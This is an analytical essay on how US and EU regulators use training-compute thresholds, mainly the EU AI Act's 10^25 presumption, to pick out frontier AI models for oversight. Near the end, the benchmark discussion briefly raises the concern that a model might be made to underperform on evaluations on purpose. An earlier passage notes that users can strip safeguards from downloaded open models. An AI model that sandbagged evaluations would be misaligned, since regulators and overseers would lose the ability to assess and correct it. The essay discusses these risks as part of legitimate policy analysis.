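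Some of the framework leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several people briefed by the White House, who said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and a source said the same in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). None of these accounts mentions compute. Officials could still use compute privately, for example to choose which models to ask about, but there is no public evidence that they do.

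The leaked definition also depends on more than capability, since it leaves out open models, and keeping a model's weights private does not make it better at hacking. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons for the exclusion. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, which would make a review less useful, and the administration wants American companies to build open models that compete with Chinese ones. The White House has not commented.

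Commerce also restricted particular models without using a general threshold. On June 12 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export its Mythos and Fable models or transfer them to foreign persons, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026) reports that the controls ended on June 30. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, as BIS had done with model weights in January 2025. By naming two products in a letter, Commerce avoided having to define which models are dangerous, but it gave other developers little basis for predicting whether their own models might be restricted.

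The Center for American Progress considers the framework voluntary "in name only". After the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it more broadly once the administration approved. These events predate the framework, so they are evidence of pressure on developers but not of how the framework works. The center wants Congress to set clear procedures and limits for restricting a model. It describes the recently introduced Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these issues.

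### What a capability test can replace

A cyber test measures a capability directly instead of inferring it from compute. A developer therefore can't avoid it by finding a more efficient training method, and the government doesn't have to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve. But the government still has to infer harm from capability, and testers can underestimate a model if they fail to draw out its full abilities.

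The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is narrower than the definition in Biden's order, which included evading human control and helping with biological and other weapons. A model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a pathogen could fall below a cyber threshold. The leaked phrase "national security risks" might cover that model, but without a definition, people outside the process can't tell whether it does.

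Capability tests also come late in the process. Executive Order 14409 lets developers consult the government about models under development, but officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The September 2024 proposal would have required notice up to six months before a training run, early enough for the government to ask how the company planned to protect the model from theft. Developers can calculate whether a planned run will exceed 10^26 operations, but they have to ask the government where a model stands against a classified benchmark.

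Compute thresholds and capability tests can work together. The September 2024 proposal would have used compute to select models, then required their developers to hand over any red-team results. Executive Order 14409 strengthens the testing by having the government do it, but it has no public rule for selecting models, so the government depends on developers to offer them for testing.

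## The EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. The strictest of these rules cover models with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must evaluate and red-team them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Training compute helps determine which models fall into this category. Unlike Executive Order 14110, the Act gives a reason for using compute. Recital 111 describes it as one of several approximations for a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force.

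### From compute to classification

A general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways. Article 51(1)(a) covers any model that has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a).

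Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Every model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk, so a model above the threshold is too, unless its provider rebuts the presumption. The threshold is still in force. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a consolidated text of July 27, 2026, shows no change from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025.

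The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 includes all activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. Suppose a provider spends 8 × 10^24 operations on pre-training, 10^24 on generating synthetic training data and 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. No single stage reaches the threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10^25 does. The reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 left such cases unclear. The Act's count includes more than the pre-training compute covered by the original scaling laws but, unlike the American count, leaves out integer operations.

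Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. This duty can begin before training ends because, as Recital 112 explains, providers have to allocate compute in advance and so can know early whether a model will cross the threshold. A provider planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations therefore can't wait until the run has passed 10^25. Recital 112 says early notice is especially important for open-source models, because compliance measures may be harder to implement once anyone can download the model.

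### What a provider has to disprove

Under Article 51(2), a model above the threshold is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Recitals 111 and 112 refer to a presumption that the model poses systemic risks. The difference affects what a provider has to disprove. If the presumption is about capabilities, benchmark results well below those of the leading models should be enough to rebut it, but if it is about risk, a provider might concede that its model is as capable as the leading models and argue that it still poses no systemic risks.

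A recital can't override an article, which favors the reading about capabilities. But Article 52(2), which sets out the rebuttal procedure, also refers to risk. It lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, even though the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) of having high-impact capabilities. Read literally, this excludes providers whose models lack those capabilities. The drafters can hardly have wanted that, so "meets" must include models that the Act only presumes to meet the condition.

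Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a provider who shows that its model lacks these capabilities has also shown that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise describes the condition as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, although it confusingly labels this the "compute threshold condition".

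It would be harder for a provider to concede the capabilities and dispute only the risk. According to Recital 111, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and a model with high-impact capabilities should count as posing them. The provider would also have to point to characteristics of the model itself. A lack of dangerous knowledge might qualify, but a small customer base probably would not.

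The provider bears the burden of proof throughout. The Commission must reject arguments that the provider does not sufficiently substantiate, and it doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous or even capable.

### Designation below the threshold

A compute threshold will miss some highly capable models. The Commission can designate these on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists seven criteria that it must take into account:

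- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the dataset;
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, training time or energy use;
- the types of input and output;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools;
- reach in the EU's internal market;
- the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria in the annex largely measure the same thing, because under the 6ND rule a language model's parameters and training tokens determine its compute. A model below 10^25 operations will usually have to stand out in some other way to justify designation, most naturally in its benchmark results. The annex assigns no weights to the criteria, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion.

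The annex mentions biological sequences only as an example of an unusual input or output. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold for biological models, a thousand times lower than its general one. The AI Act leaves these models to case-by-case judgment, and a model that can only analyze proteins probably falls outside these rules because it isn't general-purpose.

The annex's criterion on reach fits awkwardly with Article 3(65), which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and a cheap, mediocre model could easily meet that threshold. It is unclear whether the Commission could designate such a model for its reach alone.

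Designation also puts the burden of proof on the Commission instead of the provider. A provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Recital 111's two standards for compute

Recital 111 states only that, according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, compute is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It links compute directly to capability without mentioning loss or scaling laws. Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, but it also lists many other influences, including misuse, reliability, access to tools and how easily someone can remove the safeguards.

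Recital 111 later sets a much higher standard. Thresholds, tools and benchmarks "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Compute comes closest to this standard for overall capability. ORCG's policy paper *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* cites a strong correlation between training compute and a model's performance. But Erben and colleagues found compute to be an unreliable predictor of performance on any single task. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. Generality is less of a problem because the threshold applies only to models that already count as general-purpose.

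The two standards can be reconciled by reading the demand for strong prediction as applying to the whole set of measures. The recital calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and says benchmarks and other indicators should supplement it. Several approximations might predict well together even if none does alone. But Article 51 doesn't name a benchmark or set a score, so when the rules began to apply, compute was the only measure in the article that a provider could check against a number.

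Compute was also a better indicator in 2023 than its record of predicting performance on single tasks suggests. Article 51(2) only needs compute to identify models that match the most advanced ones, not to predict a model's exact abilities. In December 2023, the law professor Hacker (2023) knew of only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two other models above 10^25 operations. A model above the threshold was then very likely to be among the best in the world, even without a reliable relation between compute and capability, because only the leading developers had used that much compute. A threshold that works for this reason will stop working once many other developers can afford to cross it.

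Pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with contributors from Google DeepMind, argues that pre-training compute was a reasonable proxy for capabilities at the time but that the proxy has been breaking down since. The recital's claim about the state of the art was therefore defensible in 2023, but already less secure by August 2024, the date the recital ties it to.

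Recital 111 also points out that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release, or when other companies start building on it. A regulator who wants to act earlier has to use an approximation, even if it predicts imperfectly. This is a good reason to use compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler also recommend, but it doesn't make compute a strong predictor.

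### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models, which keep improving, but the threshold of 10^25 operations stays the same until the Commission changes it.

The gap between the threshold and frontier training compute can widen quickly. If frontier compute starts at GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations and doubles every ten months, the rate Scharre gave in 2023, it reaches about 2.4 × 10^26 after three years, or 24 times the threshold. If it doubles every six months, the other estimate from that time, it reaches about 1.3 × 10^27, or 128 times the threshold. The Act would still presume that a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations matches the most capable models.

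Under Article 52, a model above the threshold that poses no systemic risk is supposed to be an exception. As the most advanced models are trained with compute further above 10^25 operations, more providers could truthfully argue that their own models are far less advanced. The Commission would then have to examine many such claims, or providers would accept duties that the definition doesn't justify. Models also fall behind as they age. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023 and no longer is. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a model it has designated, but Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the category through the compute presumption and has since fallen behind.

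Under Article 51(3) of the Act, the Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts to amend the thresholds and supplement benchmarks and indicators "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts are Commission rules that change details of a law and that Parliament or the Council can block. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reads the provision as a statutory duty to update the thresholds, but the words "when necessary" make that duty hard to enforce. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update.

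Article 51(3) gives two examples of developments that could justify an amendment, algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency. They affect the threshold differently.

The Act is meant to cover models that match the current best, not every model as capable as GPT-4. The threshold therefore need not fall just because better methods might let a developer reproduce GPT-4 below it, with a quarter of the original compute (5 × 10^24 operations). If all developers adopt the better methods and the leaders keep using more compute, the threshold should rise. It should fall only if some developers can match the best models with much less compute than their rivals.

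More efficient hardware doesn't change what an operation contributes to training. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, argues that improving hardware makes FLOPs a less precise measure of performance, but this confuses a count of operations with a speed. Kutterer defines FLOPs as operations per second, as does Hub France IA (2023) in an industry statement on the negotiations. Better hardware does make operations cheaper, so more developers can reach 10^25 and the leading ones can go far beyond it. Listing hardware efficiency as a ground for amending the threshold therefore makes sense only if the threshold is meant to follow the frontier.

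The main scientific objection to the compute proxy is that the capability that a given amount of compute can produce changes over time. Article 51(3) acknowledges this by naming algorithmic improvements. Heim and Koessler expect better algorithms to weaken the link between a fixed threshold and risk, but perhaps gradually enough to give a regulator time to respond. The Act relies on the Commission to respond in that time.

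### How negotiators arrived at 10^25

The Commission's April 2021 proposal set no compute threshold. It placed most duties on providers of AI systems for high-risk uses and, according to Kutterer, was written mostly with narrow models in mind. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the European Parliament proposed duties for all foundation models (then the term for general-purpose models), regardless of their risk category, in June 2023, after ChatGPT's success. A compute criterion appeared that autumn, while Parliament, the Commission and the member states' governments in the Council were negotiating the final text.

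| Text | Compute threshold | Role of user numbers | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidency note, October 17, 2023 | No figure | Separate tier for widely used systems | When needed, after consultation |
| Presidency compromise, November 28 | 10^26 | Second presumption, at 10,000 business users | Commission may adopt implementing acts |
| Compromise text, December 6 | 10^25, cumulative | One criterion for designation | Commission may adopt delegated acts |
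| Final Act | 10^25, cumulative | One criterion for designation | Commission must adopt delegated acts when necessary |

The idea appears in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that Spain wrote as chair of the Council to prepare governments for the negotiations. It proposed extra duties for "very capable foundation models", whose capabilities go beyond the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. The note explains that no tools existed to predict or measure those capabilities, so researchers had identified proxies such as training compute. It adds that this proxy came from very recent research, rested solely on calculations for large language models and depended on several factors. The final Act applies the threshold to all general-purpose models, and its recitals don't repeat the caveat about language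 models.

The Spanish note gave no figure, but suggested a threshold matching the compute expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025. It already contained the rebuttable presumption and the power to cover models below the threshold. It is less certain that Spain came up with the compute criterion, because Kutterer writes that unpublished Commission proposals also guided the agreement.

Supporters of the criterion openly relied on scaling. The ORCG paper recommends compute as the primary metric for an initial threshold because compute correlates with performance.

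Google lobbied against it. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023), Google accepted that larger models tended to be more capable, but only when the architecture, training algorithm and dataset were held constant. It pointed to small models that performed surprisingly well, such as Mistral 7B, and to models that learn from the outputs of larger ones. Google wanted any extra tier to depend on performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars.

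Google had an obvious interest in avoiding the new duties, but its technical point was correct, and Article 51(3) now reflects it. Its alternative had a serious gap, since Google acknowledged that such tests were not yet commonly established or defined. Google also argued that compute can't measure risk, because two models could use equal compute when only one had gone through careful data checks and safety testing. That is true, but the example works against Google's position, because a threshold that triggers mandatory testing would make the careless developer do the missing work.

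The larger political dispute was over whether to have binding rules for these models at all. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation" with minimal requirements, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023). Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that talks on November 27 ended without progress on the issue.

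The next day the Spanish presidency circulated a compromise with the first figure. This second note (Council of the EU, 2023), which has the same title as the October one, contains a presumption at "10~26", evidently a typing error for 10^26. It also presumes a significant market impact for models with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The note defines a floating-point operation in exactly the same words as Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed four weeks earlier. The drafters had evidently read the order, and they probably took 10^26 from it too.

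Eight days later, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated December 6, cut the threshold by a factor of ten to 10^25 and added the word "cumulative". It also demoted the figure of 10,000 business users to a criterion for designation. A remnant of the earlier draft survives in Article 51(3) of the final Act, which refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 although paragraph 1 contains no number. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) notes that negotiators had provisionally agreed on the 10^25 rule by December 7. They reached a deal on the whole Act on December 8. A later draft, in Algolia's *Article 52a*, turned the Commission's power to update the threshold into a duty.

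Neither draft explains the change from 10^26 to 10^25, but the lower threshold brought GPT-4, the best-known model on the market, into the category. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the November threshold and twice the December one. The October note, by contrast, was meant to cover future models. The negotiators may also have lowered the compute threshold to make up for dropping the presumption based on users.

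The Commission's public comments are consistent with an intention to cover existing products. At a press conference the following Monday, it said it had chosen the criterion to include important generative AI models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. It would not say which existing models qualified, saying that companies were best placed to assess that and that the rules were not written with particular companies in mind.

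Hacker considered the 10^25 threshold too high because so few existing models exceeded it. But Clark was looking ahead to what developers could soon afford to train, and in March 2024 he predicted that the threshold would affect far more companies than lawmakers expected.

The Commission also explained that it used compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more powerful, an explanation that Privacy-Web's *Hoe worden AI modellen voor algemene doeleinden gereguleerd* appears to reproduce. This is the loosest form of scaling-law reasoning, a claim about models on average, and is much weaker than the strong prediction that Recital 111 calls for. A year after the deal, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) stated that the Commission could adjust the threshold or introduce additional ones.

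## How the Commission has applied and questioned the 10^25 threshold

The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold, but so far it has kept the threshold and explained how to apply it. It published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* on July 18, 2025, two weeks before the rules for these models took effect. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In October 2025, its Joint Research Centre (JRC) published two outside studies relevant to the threshold. One recommends raising it to 10^26, and the other proposes a way to identify the most capable models from benchmark scores.

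### A second threshold at 10^23

The systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, so a provider must first determine whether its model qualifies. The Act's definition requires significant generality and competence at a wide range of tasks, but gives no test for either. The Commission thought models too varied for a list of required capabilities, so its guidelines again use training compute. Under them, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

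The Commission based the 10^23 threshold on Recital 98, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. To convert this into compute, the Commission looked at eight unnamed commercial models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The threshold therefore reflects how companies were training small models in 2025, not a point at which models become general.

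The smallest of the eight models was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues built to show the best use of a fixed compute budget, was trained on about 20 per parameter. Developers make the commercial choice to train small models far beyond that ratio because small models are cheap to run afterwards.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, shows that an earlier working paper had proposed 10^22. The Commission explains that several of its original examples fell below 10^23, but that these were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The tenfold increase to 10^23 therefore came from a decision about whom to regulate, not from new evidence about what models of that size can do.

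In its guidelines, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A chess program trained with 10^24 operations is not a general-purpose model, because it can't generate language or images. A model that only transcribes speech meets both the compute and output conditions but still falls outside the definition, because it can do only one thing. An unusually versatile model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations does count as general-purpose, though. The Commission may add benchmarks to the test later.

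### What counts toward 10^25

For the 10^23 test, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, but for the systemic-risk threshold it generally counts all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Counts toward 10^25 | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other updates to the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
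| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including samples the provider discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into the model or starts from | Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the model learns from |
| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

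The rule that discarded samples count can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a provider uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of training text, and keeps the best tenth. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the text takes 8 × 10^24 operations, four-fifths of the threshold, before training of the new model begins. If only the text it kept counted, the figure would be 8 × 10^23. If the provider made the text public, it could leave out all of this compute, even though the new model would learn just as much from the text. The Commission's reason is that nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from other public data.

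Excluding the parent model's training compute is harder to defend if the threshold is meant to measure capability. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one and can acquire much of its ability. A provider could train the parent with 10^26 operations and the smaller model with 5 × 10^24, and the smaller model would stay below the threshold unless generating the parent's outputs took another 5 × 10^24. In 2023, Google cited such models as an objection to compute thresholds. The presumption doesn't apply to a distilled model that stays below the threshold, but the Commission can still designate it.

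In the JRC's study on compute, Erben and colleagues proposed counting a computation only if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Ordinary synthetic data meets neither condition, because another developer could reuse it. They add that the number of rejected samples varies so much that compute per sample means little. The Commission instead followed Recital 111, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

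The study's best example of compute that must count comes from AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from the move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models trained with reinforcement learning raise the same problem, because they too generate much of the data they learn from.

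Unlike Executive Order 14110, the guidelines specify that all floating-point operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, and that a provider may estimate its total from either its hardware or the model's architecture. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgment, so a model with an estimate of 9 × 10^24, made in good faith, could have used 1.17 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues wanted providers to report both estimates and use the geometric mean, partly because a large difference between the two would expose mistakes.

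The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as development of the same model, and tells providers to monitor compute throughout the model's life. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations could therefore cross the threshold through later updates. This fits poorly with Recital 111, which refers to compute used before deployment.

### Models that another company modifies

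The guidelines treat a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. When the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one has high-impact capabilities too.

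The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute in a larger model. Under an absolute limit, the same modification would have counted on a large model but not on a small one. That argument is sound, but it doesn't explain why the Commission chose one third. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model's capabilities or risks significantly, but cites no experiments to support this.

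There is evidence that much smaller modifications can matter. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the training compute for R1, its reasoning model, on the later stages that taught it to reason, or about a quarter as much as it used on pre-training. If another company had carried out those stages on DeepSeek's pre-trained model, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold and would not have become a provider, even though it had added the ability that made R1 famous. The study also describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning with about 2% of its original compute.

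The rule also leaves a small gap near the threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the resulting model has used 1.05 × 10^25 in total, which is above the threshold. But the second company has added only 31% of the original compute, so the guidelines don't normally make it a provider, and the first company isn't responsible for what others do to its model. The Commission calls the rule indicative, so it could decide such a case differently. It concedes that few modifications now meet the criterion and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

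### Rebutting the presumption with a forecast

The guidelines confirm that a provider whose model exceeds the threshold can avoid the systemic-risk classification by showing that the model is less capable than the leading ones. The wording of Article 52 had left this unclear.

A provider has to submit its arguments with its notification. This often happens before training, when there is no model to test, so the Commission accepts "actual or forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". A provider could train a series of small models with its planned method, fit a curve to their results, and extend the curve to the full run. If the predicted scores fell well short of the leading models' scores, the provider could use them as the main argument in its rebuttal.

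The EU's rules use scaling-law reasoning most explicitly here, where it can rebut the presumption. The guidelines cite the 2020 scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues, but only for the 6ND estimate. Article 51 presumes that any developer who uses enough compute gets a highly capable model. A scaling analysis is much closer to what the original experiments tested, because it predicts what one developer's method will produce.

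Still, the forecast has to predict benchmark scores from compute, which is the less reliable step. A curve fitted to pre-training runs also can't account for what reinforcement learning will add later. The Commission seems aware of this, since it strongly advises providers to describe anything else that may affect capability, including data quality, training techniques, context length and the tools the model will use.

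When the Commission judges whether a model is among the most advanced, it also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Of two models with the same predicted scores, one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations therefore has a better chance of staying out of the category than one trained with 10^26. That is reasonable if the forecasts are doubtful, but it also means that a provider has to argue against the compute proxy to a Commission that still gives it some weight.

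The standard of proof is high, since a provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. A provider can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission regards a model with well-controlled risks as still having those risks. Filing a rebuttal doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially, for example if the finished model performs much better than forecast.

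The comparison with the most advanced models takes place at the time of notification, so the guidelines don't help a provider whose model has since fallen behind.

### The case for raising the threshold to 10^26

Guidelines can't change a number in the Act, which requires a delegated act. The JRC study gives the most detailed official-looking argument for one, though its conclusions are not the Commission's. It is one of six studies by a pool of outside experts. According to the European Commission (2025), the experts worked closely with its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and their work informed the guidelines.

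Erben and colleagues call compute the best available proxy for capability before deployment, based on scaling laws. They cite data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly went with lower loss, and note that compute grew by eight orders of magnitude over a decade of progress. But they report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Models such as OpenAI's o1 improve their answers by computing longer when someone uses them, which doesn't count as training compute. Developers also train on synthetic data and update their models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. They acknowledge that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

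The authors conclude that regulators should give up tracking a particular level of capability and use compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They consider 10^25 too low for this and recommend 10^26, because the lower threshold also covers earlier-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk.

The threshold should fall if a regulator wants to keep covering a given capability, which takes less compute as algorithms improve, and rise if the regulator wants to cover only the leading models, whose compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If, each year, better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability and frontier compute grows by a factor of 4.5, a threshold of 10^25 would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^24 after two years to keep covering the same capability, or rise to 2 × 10^26 to cover only the leading models. The second figure is 80 times the first, so no single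 threshold can serve both purposes.

The Act ties high-impact capabilities to the most advanced models, which supports the study's recommendation.

The study gives two other reasons for a higher threshold. First, society may adapt to a capability, for example by building defenses against its misuse, so a model that was once risky may no longer be. Second, the regulator can assess only a limited number of models. The study's projection of how many models would be above 10^25 in August 2026 ranged from a few dozen to more than a thousand. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the AI Act's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin. That would be nearly two people per model if the unit had 20 models to examine, but more than five models per person if it had 200.

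The capacity argument is weaker than it looks, though, because providers have to carry out their own duties whether or not the Commission examines their models. The Commission could leave those duties in place at 10^25 and choose a shorter list of models for its own evaluations. It would still have to decide rebuttals, and a low threshold leads to more of them as the training compute of frontier models rises further above it.

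The study doesn't derive 10^26 from its target of 10 to 20 models either, since its projection covers only 10^25. The higher threshold would also soon be outdated, because frontier compute rises tenfold in about a year and a half at the growth rates the study cites. The study therefore proposes updating the threshold continually. One option is to set it automatically at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would save the regulator work but make planning difficult, and a leading developer could shift the threshold for everyone by choosing whether to disclose a large run. The study's preferred option is continuous assessment by an expert body, and it also suggests a formal review twice a year.

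The paper names two developments that could make this approach fail. The first is that algorithms might improve faster than compute grows. Lowering the threshold in response would bring in many old models, unless the rule also took into account when they were built. The second, more serious possibility is that developers stop training larger base models and get their gains from post-training that uses little compute. A lower threshold would then cover many ordinary models and still miss the best ones. The paper found no sign of this in 2025, but it documents a growing share of compute going to post-training, which is a step in that direction.

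They also answer the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the legal thresholds have no clear scientific basis. They agree with much of this, but reply that the Commission can designate small models individually, so the threshold needn't catch everything. That works only if the Commission uses the power, and each designation takes staff time that a higher threshold is supposed to save.

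One of the study's proposals uses scaling laws to check the compute that providers declare. If compute predicts performance, a regulator can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores and investigate providers whose models score unexpectedly well for the compute declared. Such a result could justify questions, but it would be weak evidence of under-reporting because better methods could also explain it.

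### Identifying the leading models from benchmark scores

In the second JRC study, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) try to measure high-impact capabilities directly. They use "observational scaling laws", so called because researchers look for patterns in the scores of existing models instead of training a series of new ones. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few underlying factors can account for most of the differences among models. These factors rise fairly regularly with the logarithm of compute.

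The method finds the most important of these factors with principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique for summarizing many related measurements in a few numbers. The method has five steps.

1. Choose varied benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered and that are cheap to run. The worked example uses MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).
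2. Test a wide range of models and put the scores in a table. The example has 33 models.
3. Rescale each benchmark by subtracting its average score and dividing by its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores doesn't dominate.
4. Find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model. This is the first principal component, which the authors interpret as general capability. In the example it accounts for 69% of the variation.
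5. Pick a reference model at the edge of the category. Any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities.

With the scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, the example gives

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The illustration uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its reference model. GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four benchmarks, giving a combined score of about 0.98 with these rounded weights and 0.99 with the exact ones.

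The formula doesn't include training compute. The method takes its statistics from research on scaling laws but doesn't infer capability from compute, so its results can differ from those of the compute threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the legal threshold, so the Act presumes that it matches the most advanced models. In the example it scored 0.52, well below GPT-4o, and ranked 13th of 33. A provider in Meta's position could use such a result to rebut the presumption.

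The example also shows how benchmark tests go wrong. DeepSeek-R1 came 31st because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept, and a regulator would have to run the tests much more carefully. The ranking was otherwise fairly stable, and barely changed when they removed any one of the four benchmarks. But removing one benchmark at a time can't reveal an error that affects a model on all of them, as R1's did.

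To limit costs, the authors suggest testing in stages, so that a model scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro, for instance, would need no further tests. They would add tests of models working as agents on tasks such as fixing problems in real software. A provider might make its model underperform on purpose. The authors rely partly on reputation to prevent this, since a low score puts off customers. They would also let the regulator's result replace the provider's if it was substantially better.

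Benchmarks become outdated even faster than compute thresholds. The authors chose GPT-4o as the reference model in February 2025, but by July they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic. They recommend updating the benchmarks, the reference model and the testing instructions every six months. Choosing the reference model is a policy decision rather than a statistical one, and it determines how many models the category contains.

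Benchmarks require a finished model, so they are better used at a later stage than compute, either as evidence in a rebuttal or as grounds for designating a capable model below 10^25. The Commission could also adopt them by delegated act as a test under Article 51, though the paper leaves open whether its method would be suitable for that.

### Enforcement at an unchanged threshold

The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. Since then, there has been no public sign that the Commission has adopted a delegated act changing the number, or designated a model below it because of its capabilities.

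The Commission has been able to rule on rebuttals and designate models since August 2, 2025. A year later it gained enforcement powers, which let it request information, evaluate models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

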